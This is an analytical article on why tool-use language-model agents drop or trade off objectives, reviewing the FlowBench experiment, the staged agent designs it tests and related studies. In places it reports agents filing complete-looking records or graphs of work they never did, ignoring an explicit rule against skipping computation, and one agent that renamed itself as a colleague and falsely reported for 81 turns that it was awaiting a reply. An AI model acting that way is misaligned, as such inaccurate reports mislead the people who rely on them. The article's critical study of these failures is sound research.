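# Cognitive burden in tool-use agents: how language models forget objectives or trade one against another

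## Tool-use agents and the idea of cognitive burden

A tool-use agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling external functions and reading their results. People use such agents to write and debug software, do research and handle routine office work. Many of these jobs require more than one result, such as a bug fix and a changelog entry, or a customer refund and a record of it. Agents sometimes finish the main job and leave out the second deliverable, or protect one deliverable at the other's expense. Some researchers attribute these failures to "cognitive burden", the supposed load of handling several objectives, a long history of steps and many tools at once.

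### What the model sees

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or move money by itself. Tool calls let it do such things through other software. The developer gives the model the name of each available function, a description of what it does and the arguments it takes. The model can then output a structured request that names a function and fills in the arguments. Ordinary software runs the function and returns the result as text. The model "never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, and it sees only the function's description and result, not its code. The harness is the software that passes these messages back and forth.

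The model starts each step from a blank state. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex therefore sends the model the standing instructions, the list of tools, the user's request and everything that has happened since, including the model's earlier reasoning, its calls and their results, at every step. After each call, the harness adds the new items at the end and sends everything again, so the old input is an exact prefix of the new one. One user request can set off hundreds of calls, and the input grows with each one. The transcript is the instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results in view at a given step.

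Nothing else carries over from one step to the next, so a developer who wants the model to have more memory must add it. Anthropic, for instance, publishes a memory tool for keeping notes. The model still receives those notes as an ordinary tool result, after making a call to read them.

So an instruction from the start of the run is normally still in the transcript, word for word, at step forty. The exception is when the transcript approaches the context window, the limit on how much input a model accepts at once. The harness then has to shrink the transcript. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how Codex, Claude Code and other popular agents do this. They replace the history with a shorter version, usually a summary, and send only that version from then on. Whatever the summary leaves out no longer reaches the model, even if the harness keeps the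 full log on disk. An agent may therefore omit a deliverable because the instruction for it is gone. This failure is easier to explain than one in which the instruction is still in the input and the agent does not act on it.

### The refund task as a ReAct loop

The standard design for tool-use agents comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), whose name combines "reasoning" and "acting". At step *t*, an agent chooses its next action based on its context *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ), the sequence of observations and actions so far. ReAct expands the set of possible actions *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. An action from *L*, called a "thought", doesn't change the outside world or return an observation. It affects later steps only by being added to the context.

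One purpose of ReAct's thoughts was to keep track of the task. Yao and colleagues tested ReAct with Google's PaLM model on ALFWorld, a text game in which the player does household chores. The best ReAct prompt solved 71% of games, and the best prompt without thoughts solved 45%. The agents without thoughts failed to break goals into parts or lost track of the state of the house. On the chore type that involves two objects, however, the best score was 41% both with and without thoughts. The test had only 134 games across six chore types, so the tie is weak evidence.

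Now take a small invented task. An online shop tells its agent to refund order 4417 and, when finished, to file a record of the steps taken. The agent has four tools: one looks up an order, one lists a customer's payment methods, one issues a refund and one files a record. A successful ReAct run might go like this:

1. The model writes that it needs the order's details and calls the look-up tool. The result shows a $60 purchase, paid by card.
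2. It writes that the money should go back to the card and calls the refund tool. The result is an error: the card has expired.
3. It writes that it needs another way to pay the customer and calls the payment-methods tool, which returns a bank account.
4. It calls the refund tool again with the bank account. The result confirms the payment.
5. It writes that the refund is complete and the record is outstanding, then calls the record tool with an account of the steps so far. The result confirms the filing.
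6. It writes a closing message with no tool call in it, and the loop ends.

A small change at step 5 is enough to cause the first basic failure. The model correctly writes that the refund has gone through, then goes straight to the closing message, so the customer has the money but the shop has no record of the refund.

Nothing in the loop prevents this. In the pseudocode that Tirmazi and colleagues give for a typical agent, the harness repeats the cycle until the model produces an output without a tool call, then shows that output to the user. It does not check the work against the instruction. The run therefore ends whether that output reports only a refund or both a refund and a record.

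The omission may well happen at that point because the recent text is all about cards and errors, and the payment confirmation looks like an ending. But one could give a similar explanation for almost any omission, so we need the experiments to test this one.

### The same task with the plan first

Plan-first designs grew out of a different worry, that models skip steps. In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) looked at 100 arithmetic problems that GPT-3 had answered after the standard instruction "Let's think step by step", and found that it had skipped a necessary step in 12 of them. They replaced the instruction with one that asked the model to devise a plan and then carry it out. Average accuracy on six sets of arithmetic problems rose from 70.4% to 72.9%, and to 76.7% with a longer version of the prompt that also asked for variables and intermediate results. The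 model had no tools, so no outside result could upset its plan.

A plan-and-execute agent works the same way with tool calls. The model writes the whole plan, then carries out its steps. For the refund task, the plan might be to look up the order, refund the card, file the record, and tell the customer. The advantage is that filing the record is in the plan before the work begins, so a model that follows the plan will get to it.

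The weak point is the second line, which assumes that the card works. The look-up succeeds, but the refund call returns the expired-card error. An agent that revises its plan at this point will fetch the other payment method and recover. An agent that treats the plan as a script will go on to the third line and file a complete, well-formed record of a refund that never happened. This is the second basic failure, in which the shop gets its record but the customer is not refunded.

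In a worse version of this failure, the model writes the record of steps before it touches the order. It can do this as soon as it has a plan, because a record of steps looks a lot like a plan. If it then treats the completed record as a sign that the work is done, it may never attempt the refund.

Either design can fail in either way. A plan can leave out the record, and a ReAct agent can file one too early. But each design seems more prone to a different failure. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report both patterns in *FlowMind*, in an experiment with a similar pair of deliverables. They call the first objective forgetting and the second objective interference.

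### Single-stage and staged agents

Both versions of the refund agent are single-stage agents, meaning that they pursue all their objectives in one run, with all their tools available throughout. An agent that writes a plan at the start is still single-stage, because the same run has to produce both the refund and the record, and the record tool is available before the refund is paid. Liu and colleagues therefore class ReAct and plan-and-execute together.

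A staged agent splits the work into phases, each with its own objective and tools. In the shop, the first phase would get the order and the payment tools, and no mention of a record. When it ended, the harness would start a second phase with the log of the first and only the record tool. Ordinary software, rather than the model, thus ensures that the agent turns to the record. Liu and colleagues propose an execute-summarize design that works this way. Staging does sacrifice some flexibility. If the log shows that the refund never went through, the second phase has no tool to pay it.

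Staged agents also exist outside this line of research. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examined the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that two, AutoCodeRover and Prometheus, run in distinct stages with different tools in each. AutoCodeRover first searches the code for the fault and then writes the patch. Anthropic has described a system that builds applications over several hours using three agents: a planner, a generator and an evaluator.

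Most coding agents in 2026 are still closer to ReAct. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of 11 coding agents, including the main products of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and found that nine run a plain loop of action and observation and one more runs a variant of it. Developers have added planning modes, helper agents, memory and checks on stopping around the loop. One of the agents, Hermes, rejects a final answer if the model has changed code without producing new evidence that the code works. This check would not catch a missing refund record, because it looks for evidence about code. Planning has often moved inside the loop as well. Bolin lists a tool that Codex uses to update its plan, so the plan becomes part of the transcript and the model can rewrite it when a card turns out to have expired. Rombaut found that 11 of the 13 agents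 he studied combine several kinds of loop. *Harness as a Language* (2026) describes another variant, in which the model writes code that calls the tools as ordinary functions.

The pure ReAct and plan-and-execute agents in the experiments are therefore simpler than the products people now use. This makes them good for isolating a cause, but a failure rate measured on one of them is weak evidence of how often a current commercial agent would forget the record.

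### What the word "burden" adds

The phrase "cognitive burden" comes from the psychology of human working memory, the limited store in which a person holds information while using it. People perform worse when they have to hold too much. Yao and colleagues drew the comparison with language models when they introduced the ReAct design, citing the psychologist Alan Baddeley on working memory and presenting inner speech as one way humans maintain it.

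Liu and colleagues use the comparison as an explanation. They argue that a model that must do a task and document it in the same run carries an excessive burden, which causes the errors. Their evidence for the burden is the errors themselves and the improvement when they split the work into stages. They do not measure the burden separately or show that failures rise with it. "Cognitive burden" is therefore only a label for a pattern of failures so far, though it may turn out to describe a real limit.

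The human comparison is also inexact. A clerk who forgets to file the record has usually stopped thinking about it, and nobody repeats the instruction. The model receives the instruction again at every step, so if it doesn't file the record, it is failing to use information it has, and "forgetting" is a slightly misleading word for that.

Agents often seem to fail to use information they already have. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had the language model Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The agents neglected contrary evidence rather than an instruction, so the finding is only a parallel. Still, it suggests that information in the transcript may not affect what an agent does.

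An agent can also leave a job unfinished for other reasons. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. It never copied the code. The agent had no competing deliverable, but its false belief about who had received the message was enough to stop it. *Scaling Managed Agents*, by Anthropic's engineers, reports another cause, which is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would end tasks too early as it neared its context limit. An agent that does this would tend to omit whatever came last, which in the refund task is the record. The engineers also caution that assumptions about what a model cannot do become outdated as models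 improve.

A missing record could result from any of these causes, or from a summary that dropped the instruction, so counting missing records cannot distinguish between them. To show that load causes the omissions, an experiment has to vary the load and keep the rest of the task the same.

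## The FlowBench experiment

In February 2026 Liu and colleagues asked agents to solve a problem and, in the same run, produce a workflow that could solve other problems of the same kind. A workflow here is a graph of tool calls that software can run again on new inputs. Companies want such graphs because an agent may handle the same request differently from one day to the next, while people can inspect, correct and reuse a graph. The graph is a harder second deliverable than the record in the refund example, because it has to work, while the record only had to be accurate.

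People do seem to benefit from having a graph. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, asked 20 regular users of agents to review runs that contained errors. The users were better at understanding the runs and finding the errors when they had a graph as well as the usual information. The software in that study also draws the graph after the run. Wu and colleagues cite *FlowMind* for the view that this order can work better, but they did not test it themselves.

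### The task and its scoring

FlowBench, which Liu and colleagues built for their experiment, contains 141 problems in mathematical computation, data processing, string manipulation and logical reasoning. Xiao, Ma and colleagues describe an unrelated benchmark with the same name in *FlowBench*.

The agent gets a description of the problem, documentation for a set of tools, and typically two or three example inputs with their correct outputs. The 73 easy problems require a straight sequence of two to four tool calls and come with seven to nine tools. The 45 medium problems require a branch or a loop and come with about 18 tools. The 23 hard problems require both a branch and a loop and come with about 30 tools.

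One prompt includes a toy example in which the agent must add 1, 2 and 3. It calls an addition tool and gets 6, which solves the problem. To build the second deliverable, a graph, it would use different tools. One call adds a start node that holds the input, another adds a node for the addition, and further calls add an end node and connect the three. The harness then runs the finished graph on inputs the agent has not seen, so a graph that could add only three numbers would fail on a list of four.

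FlowBench has 694 of these tests, about five per problem. A case passes only if the graph gives exactly the right output on every test for its problem. The researchers also report how often the agent completed the execution (the problem-solving part), how often it built a valid graph, and how often it did both, which they call joint success. Joint success is a much easier standard than passing, because a valid graph can still give the wrong output.

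### Four designs and five models

ReAct and plan-and-execute ran as single-stage agents. The plan-and-execute agent's plan typically had two to five steps, and the published prompts include no way to rewrite it.

The other two designs were staged and followed the execute-summarize pattern, with the problem-solving tools in the execution phase and the graph tools in the summarize phase. The summarize phase received a log of the original request, the final answer, and each call with its result. After every graph call, the harness returned the graph so far and flagged any nodes that lacked connections. "Staged ReAct" below means the agent worked step by step in both phases, and "staged plan-first" means it planned before each.

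The five models, all from 2025, were Alibaba's Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The table gives percentages of the 141 cases.

| Model | Design | Execution complete | Valid graph | Joint success | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | ReAct | 64 | 34 | 26 | 5.7 |
| | Plan-and-execute | 28 | 73 | 23 | 17.7 |
| | Staged ReAct | 65 | 73 | 52 | 18.4 |
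| | Staged plan-first | 89 | 87 | 79 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | ReAct | 81 | 34 | 31 | 14.9 |
| | Plan-and-execute | 31 | 75 | 30 | 20.6 |
| | Staged ReAct | 74 | 92 | 72 | 21.3 |
| | Staged plan-first | 89 | 94 | 85 | 24.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | ReAct | 70 | 40 | 39 | 19.3 |
| | Plan-and-execute | 26 | 47 | 21 | 19.1 |
| | Staged ReAct | 73 | 74 | 57 | 21.3 |
| | Staged plan-first | 89 | 87 | 79 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | ReAct | 74 | 85 | 72 | 21.3 |
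| | Plan-and-execute | 96 | 97 | 95 | 24.1 |
| | Staged ReAct | 98 | 86 | 84 | 26.2 |
| | Staged plan-first | 96 | 93 | 91 | 29.8 |
| GPT-5 | ReAct | 69 | 67 | 55 | 26.2 |
| | Plan-and-execute | 43 | 77 | 43 | 32.6 |
| | Staged ReAct | 79 | 94 | 74 | 23.4 |
| | Staged plan-first | 100 | 81 | 81 | 35.5 |

With the Qwen models, the two single-stage designs failed in opposite ways. ReAct completed the execution in 64% to 81% of cases but built a valid graph in only 34% to 40%. Plan-and-execute built a valid graph in 47% to 75% of cases but completed the execution in only 26% to 31%. A better model doesn't necessarily solve this. With plan-and-execute, GPT-4.1 built a valid graph and completed the execution in 95% of cases, but the newer GPT-5 did both in only 43%.

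Separating the stages raised joint success in nine of the ten comparisons. In the tenth, GPT-4.1 with a plan, it fell from 95% to 91%. The table also shows that the pass rate fell from 26.2% to 23.4% for GPT-5 with ReAct and stayed at 19.1% for Qwen3-32B with a plan, although Liu and colleagues write that their framework "consistently outperforms" the single-stage designs on pass rates as well.

In the Qwen3-32B comparison, joint success (producing both deliverables) rose from 21% to 79% with the staged agent, but the number of cases that passed did not increase. If missing deliverables had been causing this agent's failures, some of the additional cases should have passed once it produced both.

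Most of the gains in pass rate are also small. Apart from Qwen3-8B with ReAct, which rose from 5.7% to 18.4%, the changes range from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 6.4. The table gives a single figure for each condition, without error bars, and agents' scores vary a good deal from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the set-up. In one set-up, Qwen3-32B's scores ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%.

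FlowBench is less than a third of that size, so chance should matter more. The rise from 17.7% to 21.3% for Qwen3-8B with a plan amounts to five cases. The usual formula gives a 20% score on 141 cases a margin of error of about 6.6 points either way. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that such formulas usually understate the uncertainty on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. Only the rise from 5.7% to 18.4%, from 8 cases to 26, looks clearly too big to be luck.

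### How the runs failed

The researchers also sorted the failures of Qwen3-8B by type, using 200 runs of each single-stage design. ReAct failed in 190 of them. In 57, the agent solved the problem but never built a graph, which they call objective forgetting. In another 116, it only partly completed both tasks or failed at them, and the other 17 runs were empty or ended in an error. No ReAct run built a graph without doing the problem first.

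Plan-and-execute failed in 155 runs, and in 130 of those (84%) the agent built a graph without executing anything. Another 24 were partial or failed on both jobs, and one was empty or an error. No run solved the problem but left out the graph.

One of the 130 was a problem about computing a square root by repeated approximation. The plan-and-execute agent made 15 graph-building calls and no mathematical ones. Its graph was well formed but failed every test. The staged plan-first agent called a square-root tool and a rounding tool, returned its answer, and then used eight calls to build a graph that passed every test.

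Liu and colleagues call this objective interference and attribute it to a conflict between a plan fixed in advance and the need to respond to what the tools return. But this can't explain the 130 runs, because an agent that never calls a problem-solving tool gets no results that could conflict with its plan. A simpler possibility is that the agent treated the graph as the answer. The planning prompt describes the steps needed to solve the problem, and once an agent has written them down, turning them straight into a graph is a natural shortcut. The prompt does forbid skipping the computation and requires at least one step that uses a problem-solving tool, so these agents were at least ignoring an explicit rule. Determining whether the graph caused the loss requires knowing how well the same agents execute without one, a comparison left to the section on trading objectives.

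Plan-and-execute still passed more often than ReAct, 45 times in 200 runs against 10. One likely reason is that an agent with no graph scores zero however well it solved the problem, while an agent that guesses at a graph is sometimes right.

The third failure, tool-level interference, has the weakest support. The researchers found that the agent mixed problem-solving calls with graph-building calls in the same phase in 6 of 200 ReAct runs (3%) and 18 of 200 plan-and-execute runs (9%). In these runs, the agent alternated between the two kinds of call, interrupted the problem to start on the graph, or began with the graph. Every run in which it interrupted the problem failed, which the researchers treat as evidence that mixing the calls does harm.

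For ReAct, though, 95% of all runs failed. Even if all six mixed runs failed, that would happen about 74% of the time without any extra harm from mixing. Mixed runs can account for at most 6 of ReAct's 190 failures and 18 of plan-and-execute's 155. The count of mixed runs is also a poor test of the idea, because an agent can pick the wrong tool when the list is too long without ever mixing the two kinds, and it can mix them on purpose by recording each step in the graph as it goes.

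### The reminder test

Liu and colleagues added a variant called Enhanced ReAct to test whether the agent forgets to build a graph or is unable to. It keeps the single run and the full set of tools. The only change is a prompt to build a graph if the agent finishes the problem without building one.

With Qwen3-8B, plain ReAct had a pass rate of 4.3%. The reminder raised it to 15.1%, and separate stages raised it to 20.4%. So 10.8 of the 16.1 points gained, or about two thirds, came with the reminder alone. (The researchers' text gives 10.8 points as the gain of the staged design over plain ReAct, but that is the gain from the reminder.)

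This is the most informative experiment in the paper. It shows that, when prompted at the right moment, the agent could build a working graph in a fair number of the runs where it hadn't built one. It did so with the same crowded tool list and the whole long transcript still in view. These runs count against "burden" in the sense of having no capacity left for the graph. They fit better with an agent that has the capacity but stops too soon.

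However, the agent may never have received a clear request for a graph. The ReAct system prompt in the paper doesn't mention a graph. It tells the agent to process the examples with the available functions and then call a function named "finish" with the computed answer, so an agent that solves the problem and stops has done what the prompt requires.

The request may well have been somewhere else, such as the message containing the problem or the descriptions of the graph tools. The plan-and-execute prompts don't mention a graph either, yet those agents routinely built graphs, so something else must have prompted them to. But a hint in a tool description is much weaker than an instruction. If that was all the ReAct agent had, then the "reminder" was the first request for the graph, and the 10.8 points measure the value of a clear request. An agent can forget an objective, in the strict sense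 of failing to act on one that is still in the transcript, only if the transcript already contained it.

The remaining 5.3 points are hard to interpret because moving from the reminder to separate stages changes several things at once. Liu and colleagues credit the removal of the problem-solving tools, but the agent also gets a new prompt devoted to graphs, with instructions for recognising loops and parallel steps, and a tidy log in place of the full transcript. The feedback on missing connections may also be new, since the researchers describe it only for the summarize phase. Any of these changes could help a small model build a better graph. The 5.3 points are also within the range that Bjarnason and colleagues found between runs of an unchanged agent, so the difference may be mostly chance.

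### Finished runs and wrong graphs

Once the stages are separate, the agent in the summarize phase has one job and only the tools for it. If load were the main problem, most successful executions should now lead to a working graph. In 200 runs of staged ReAct with Qwen3-8B, the agent executed the problem successfully in 115 and turned 44 of those into a correct graph. The other 71 produced wrong graphs, with an average pass rate of zero.

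Some of the 71 graphs may have been malformed, but many well-formed graphs were also wrong. On the 141 cases in the main table, staged ReAct with this model had 52% joint success and an 18% pass rate, so in at least a third of all cases it completed the execution, built a valid graph and still failed. Liu and colleagues conclude that graph construction is the main bottleneck. This fits poorly with their emphasis on cognitive burden, because they had already removed the competing objective from graph construction.

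More likely, these models are not very good at building workflows. *Chat2Workflow* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including the same three Qwen3 sizes, on building workflows from written instructions without also having to solve a problem. The 8-billion-parameter model produced a valid workflow 14% of the time and a working one in 7% of tests, compared with 27% and 12% for the 14-billion model and 37% and 19% for the 32-billion model. The best model in the study, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 60% on working workflows. The scores aren't directly comparable across the two benchmarks, because they use different workflow formats and users in *Chat2Workflow* keep changing their requirements over several rounds. But the Qwen3 models mostly failed even when building the workflow was their only task, so a second task isn't needed to explain their failures.

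The results for GPT-5 support the same conclusion. In further runs, Liu and colleagues combined step-by-step execution with a summarize phase in which the agent planned the graph before building it. GPT-5's pass rate was 41.8%, the highest in the paper, compared with 23.4% when it built the graph step by step. Both versions executed the problem in the same way and kept the stages separate, but they differed in how the agent produced the graph. The same change raised the pass rates of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B by a few points and lowered that of Qwen3-32B by about two, so planning the graph first does not help every model.

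Even a perfect log may lack information the graph needs, because a workflow has to cover branches that the run never took. Suppose the shop's agent refunds order 4417 to a card that works. The log shows one look-up and one refund, and a graph copied from it will fail when a customer's card has expired. The log also lists calls and results without the agent's reasoning, so the model in the summarize phase has to infer why the agent chose each step. *Workflow-to-Skill* (2026), a paper on turning past runs into reusable instructions, similarly warns that summaries of runs can lose the conditions for branches and the rules for retrying.

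Liu and colleagues make a more optimistic claim in their theoretical appendix. They write a run as a trace *τ* = (*s*₀, *a*₀, …, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) of states and actions, and a workflow as a graph *W* = (*N*, *E*) of nodes and edges. A fidelity score *F*(*W*, *τ*), between 0 and 1, measures how well the graph preserves the order and dependencies of the steps. The summarize phase is supposed to pick the graph *W*\* with the highest fidelity to a successful trace *τ*\*. They state that this fidelity approaches 1 as tasks get longer (*F*(*W*\*, *τ*\*) = 1 − *o*(1)), but give no proof. The claim also assumes that the model finds the best graph, which is the step that went wrong in the 71 runs. Even a graph that matches its trace perfectly could fail on an input that requires a different branch.

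The benefit of separation also depended heavily on the kind of problem. With Qwen3-8B, staged ReAct passed 32 of the 141 cases and plain ReAct passed 8. Of the 24 extra passes, 17 were in data processing. In mathematics, staged ReAct passed 3 of 43 cases and neither single-stage design passed any. In logical reasoning, ordinary plan-and-execute did best, passing 4 of 27. These numbers are small, but if separation relieved burden in general, the gains should have been spread more evenly.

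Small models can also fail for reasons unrelated to objectives. When the researchers forced Qwen3-8B to output strictly valid JSON, a standard format for structured data, all four designs failed on the one test case. Three of the four succeeded without this constraint. The researchers removed it for the main experiments and used ordinary software to extract the calls from freer text.

### Numbers that do not agree

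*FlowMind* gives two very different counts of objective forgetting. In the main text, Liu and colleagues say that 133 of 200 failed ReAct runs, or 66.5%, were largely correct executions that ended without a graph. In the appendix, the figure is 57 of 190, or 30%. The appendix also shows that 10 of the 200 runs succeeded, so 200 can't be the number of failures.

The number 133 is also the sum of the other two appendix categories that apply to ReAct: 116 runs that were partial or failed on both jobs, and 17 that were empty or ended in an error. The researchers don't mention this. It could be a coincidence, but it would make sense if someone had reported the failures that were *not* clean omissions as the ones that were.

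The reminder test gives a rough way to choose between the two counts. In the staged design, a successful execution led to an average pass rate of about 34%. If reminded agents do about as well, 57 omissions in 200 runs should produce a gain of roughly 10 points, and 133 omissions a gain of roughly 23. The actual gain was 10.8 points, which fits the lower count much better, though this estimate ignores the differences between the two designs. If the lower count is right, clean omissions make up less than a third of ReAct's failures, and most of the other failed runs went wrong on both the problem and the graph.

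Pass rates for the same condition also vary within the paper. Plain ReAct with Qwen3-8B scores 5.7% in the main results and 4.3% in the reminder test. Staged ReAct scores 18.4% in the main results, 20.4% in the reminder test and 22.7% in an appendix table on the same 141 cases. The reminder test probably used the larger set of 200 runs, since the staged runs in that set average 20.4%. That would explain the reminder figures but not the gap between 18.4% and 22.7%. The staged design that looks best with this model also differs between the main table and the appendix. Staged plan-first beats staged ReAct by 21.3% to 18.4% in the main table but trails it by 19.9% to 22.7% in the appendix.

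Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Staged plan-first reduced output tokens by 34% to 72%. Staged ReAct reduced them by 16% with Qwen3-8B, 7% with Qwen3-14B and about 48% with the two GPT models, but increased them by 23% with Qwen3-32B. Liu and colleagues report the 34% to 72% range for their staged designs as a whole, which is too broad. These figures count only output tokens, although an agent also rereads its whole transcript at every step.

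Still, some agents wrote far less in the staged version. GPT-4.1 with plan-and-execute averaged 4,521 tokens per case when it did both jobs together, more than three times the 1,271 it averaged when it did them one after the other (696 to solve the problem and 575 to build the graph). It succeeded at both jobs about 95% of the time in either version. The difference in tokens is better evidence that combining objectives adds a real burden than most of the pass rates are, though the different prompts and shorter tool lists could explain part of it.

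### Synthetic tasks and the filter

Language models, mainly Claude and Qwen, generated the problems, tools and reference solutions in FlowBench. This gives the researchers a lot of control. The tools always return the same result for the same input, every problem has an exact answer, and software can check a graph without anyone judging it. These properties help when comparing designs that use the same model on the same problems.

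It is less suited to comparing models. *Silencer* (2025) reports that language models can score unusually well or badly on benchmarks they generated, and three of the five models in FlowBench are Qwen models. The failure rates also may not carry over to ordinary work. Of the 10,803 public templates that Wu and colleagues sorted from the automation platform n8n, 28% were for dealing with customers, 22% for data analysis, 22% for personal assistance and 19% for producing content. Real tools for such work time out, return odd results and have poor documentation. FlowBench has few surprises that could distract an agent from its second job or make a fixed plan fail.

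Liu and colleagues kept only problems that Claude could solve, so that they could attribute failures to the agent rather than to an impossible task. This works for the main table, although if Claude only had to find the right answer, some problems might still have no correct graph that these tools can build. The filter doesn't seem to cover the failure counts, the 71 wrong graphs or the reminder test, which apparently use 200 runs rather than the 141 filtered cases. Some of those failures could come from problems that Claude couldn't solve either.

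A filter of this sort also depends on the model that does the filtering. *AGORA* (2026), which presents a benchmark of office document tasks, checked this dependence. It removed tasks that all three models on a panel had solved, then gave 102 of the removed tasks to two strong models from outside the panel. Those models solved 92% and 95% of the removed tasks, compared with 59% and 50% of the tasks that stayed in, so the removed tasks were easy for strong models in general. A similar check for FlowBench would give other strong models the problems Claude failed, to find out whether those problems are impossible or just hard for Claude. Liu and colleagues do not report such a check.

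The larger difficulty is that a pass on FlowBench is a poor measure of whether an agent can keep two objectives in force. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) sets two conditions for a sound test of agents. An agent should succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and its score should reflect whether it succeeded. FlowBench does well on the second condition, because a graph that fails the tests is a bad workflow. It does poorly on the first, because an agent can remember the graph, build it at the right time and still fail because it is bad at building graphs, as Qwen3-8B repeatedly did when the stages were separated. A cleaner test would ask for something the model can reliably produce when it has no other task, such as a one-line note, and count how often the note is missing.

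## Forgetting an objective

Objective forgetting means failing to act on an objective that is still in the transcript and that the agent could have met. The refund shop's note could also be missing for at least four other reasons: the harness may have cut the instruction from the transcript, or the agent may have misunderstood it, been unable to carry it out, or decided not to follow it.

### Telling forgetting from its look-alikes

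To find out whether the harness cut the instruction, the developer has to save the exact input the model received at each step, not just the harness's full log. If the input that produced the closing message does not contain the instruction to file a record, then the harness cut the instruction and the model did not forget it.

An agent that misunderstood the instruction may have thought its closing message to the customer was the record. To check, the developer can copy the transcript up to just before that message and ask the agent what it still has to do and what would count as doing it. If the agent replies that it must call the record tool, it has understood the instruction. The developer has to use a copy because asking in the live run would also remind the agent. The test is imperfect, since a model may work out the right reading only when asked.

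Testing ability is simpler. The developer repeatedly gives the agent the log of a completed refund and the record tool, with nothing else to do. If the agent nearly always files a good record, inability can't explain many missing records. The smaller models fail this test with FlowBench's graphs.

The hardest explanation to rule out is that the agent knowingly gave up the objective. The agent might write in its reasoning that a record is unnecessary because the payment system keeps its own log, but a model can also act on a reason it never writes down. A stronger test is to remove the suspected reason, for example by stating that the payment log does not count, and run the task again. If the agent then makes the record, it probably chose to skip it the first time.

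These tests identify forgetting only by elimination. A neutral reminder gives more direct evidence. If the agent files the record after being told only to "check that you have done everything you were asked to do", it had the instruction and the ability but had not used them. The reminder in the FlowBench experiment was less neutral, because Liu and colleagues prompted the agent for the missing graph itself.

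### Prospective memory

The refund agent lacks what psychologists call prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later, at the right moment, without being asked again. Retrospective memory is recalling something when asked. When a person walks past the shop and forgets to buy milk, their prospective memory has failed, but their retrospective memory usually still works, because they can say they meant to buy some if somebody asks.

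*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests prospective memory in agents, using psychologists' distinction between time-based and event-based tasks. A time-based task is due at a set time, such as taking asthma medication at 21:00. An event-based task is due when something happens, such as booking an appointment when a slot opens or filing a record after a refund. The paper also cites research that attributes about half of people's everyday forgetting to failures of prospective memory. People are worse at remembering such tasks when their current task demands more attention, so prospective memory appeals to researchers who suspect that agents suffer from a similar burden.

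Storing an intention takes an agent no effort when the instruction is still in the transcript, but the agent has to recognise the right moment, act on it, and hold back at other times. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) describes *PM-Bench* as requiring agents to "avoid premature or unnecessary actions".

### What happens when a second task is added

In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) tested whether an extra task makes models drop an instruction they would otherwise follow. The models had no tools and wrote a single response, so the setting is much simpler than an agent's run. Each of 90 prompts asked for a piece of writing and set a rule that software can check, such as using only capital letters, avoiding commas or finishing with an exact phrase. Mittal gave the models each prompt alone and then with another task appended: a trivia question, a multiple-choice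 question, a news article to summarise, or one, three or five arithmetic problems.

The measure of forgetting is

Δ = CR(*I* alone) − CR(*I* + *T*),

where *I* is the prompt with its rule, *T* is the added task and CR is the share of responses that keep the rule. The subtraction deals with much of the ability problem. A model that can never finish on an exact phrase fails both times and adds nothing to Δ.

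Mittal tested OpenAI's o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on more than 8,000 prompts in all. Without an added task, the models followed the rule 86% to 89% of the time. Mittal reports that adding a task reduced compliance by 2 to 21%, though the drops in the results table range from 1.1 to 19.5 percentage points. The average drop was 8.9 points for o4-mini, 10.2 for DeepSeek and 6.0 for Llama.

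Compliance fell in all 18 combinations of model and task, so the effect is probably real, although several of the smaller falls could be chance. The effect does not grow steadily with the amount of extra work. DeepSeek followed the rule 78.5% of the time with one arithmetic problem, 84.4% with three and 72.2% with five.

Compliance fell most for instructions that apply at the end of the response. Adding one arithmetic problem reduced compliance with the closing-phrase rule by 50 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 17 for each of the other models. Compliance with bans on commas or particular words barely fell. Mittal's explanation is that a ban applies to every word the model writes, while a closing phrase is due only once, long after the instruction. The refund record is also due only once, long after the instruction. The sizes of these falls are very rough because there were only six prompts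 for each type of rule. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, found the opposite pattern in long conversations, where models became less likely to obey prohibitions but kept following requirements.

Some of Mittal's examples look more like misunderstanding than forgetting. One prompt asked for a rap about Alexander the Great that finished with "Peace!" and no words after it, then for a summary of a news article. The o4-mini model ended the rap with "Peace!" and went on to the summary. The checker marked this as a failure because the whole response did not end with "Peace!", although the prompt had said to finish the *song* that way. In another case, DeepSeek put quotation marks around a speech, as the prompt asked, but not around the speech and the trivia answer together.

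Mittal read all 187 responses in which a model got the added task right but broke a rule it had kept without that task. In 169 of them, which fall into four of Mittal's five categories, the model kept the rule in one part of the response but not throughout. Some of these are probably real lapses. For example, DeepSeek was told to use no commas "in your response", and it avoided them in a rewritten sentence but then used two in the arithmetic below it. In other responses, the model may have taken the rule to cover only the task it came with. Mittal's categories do not separate these responses from the real lapses.

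### What the reminder changed

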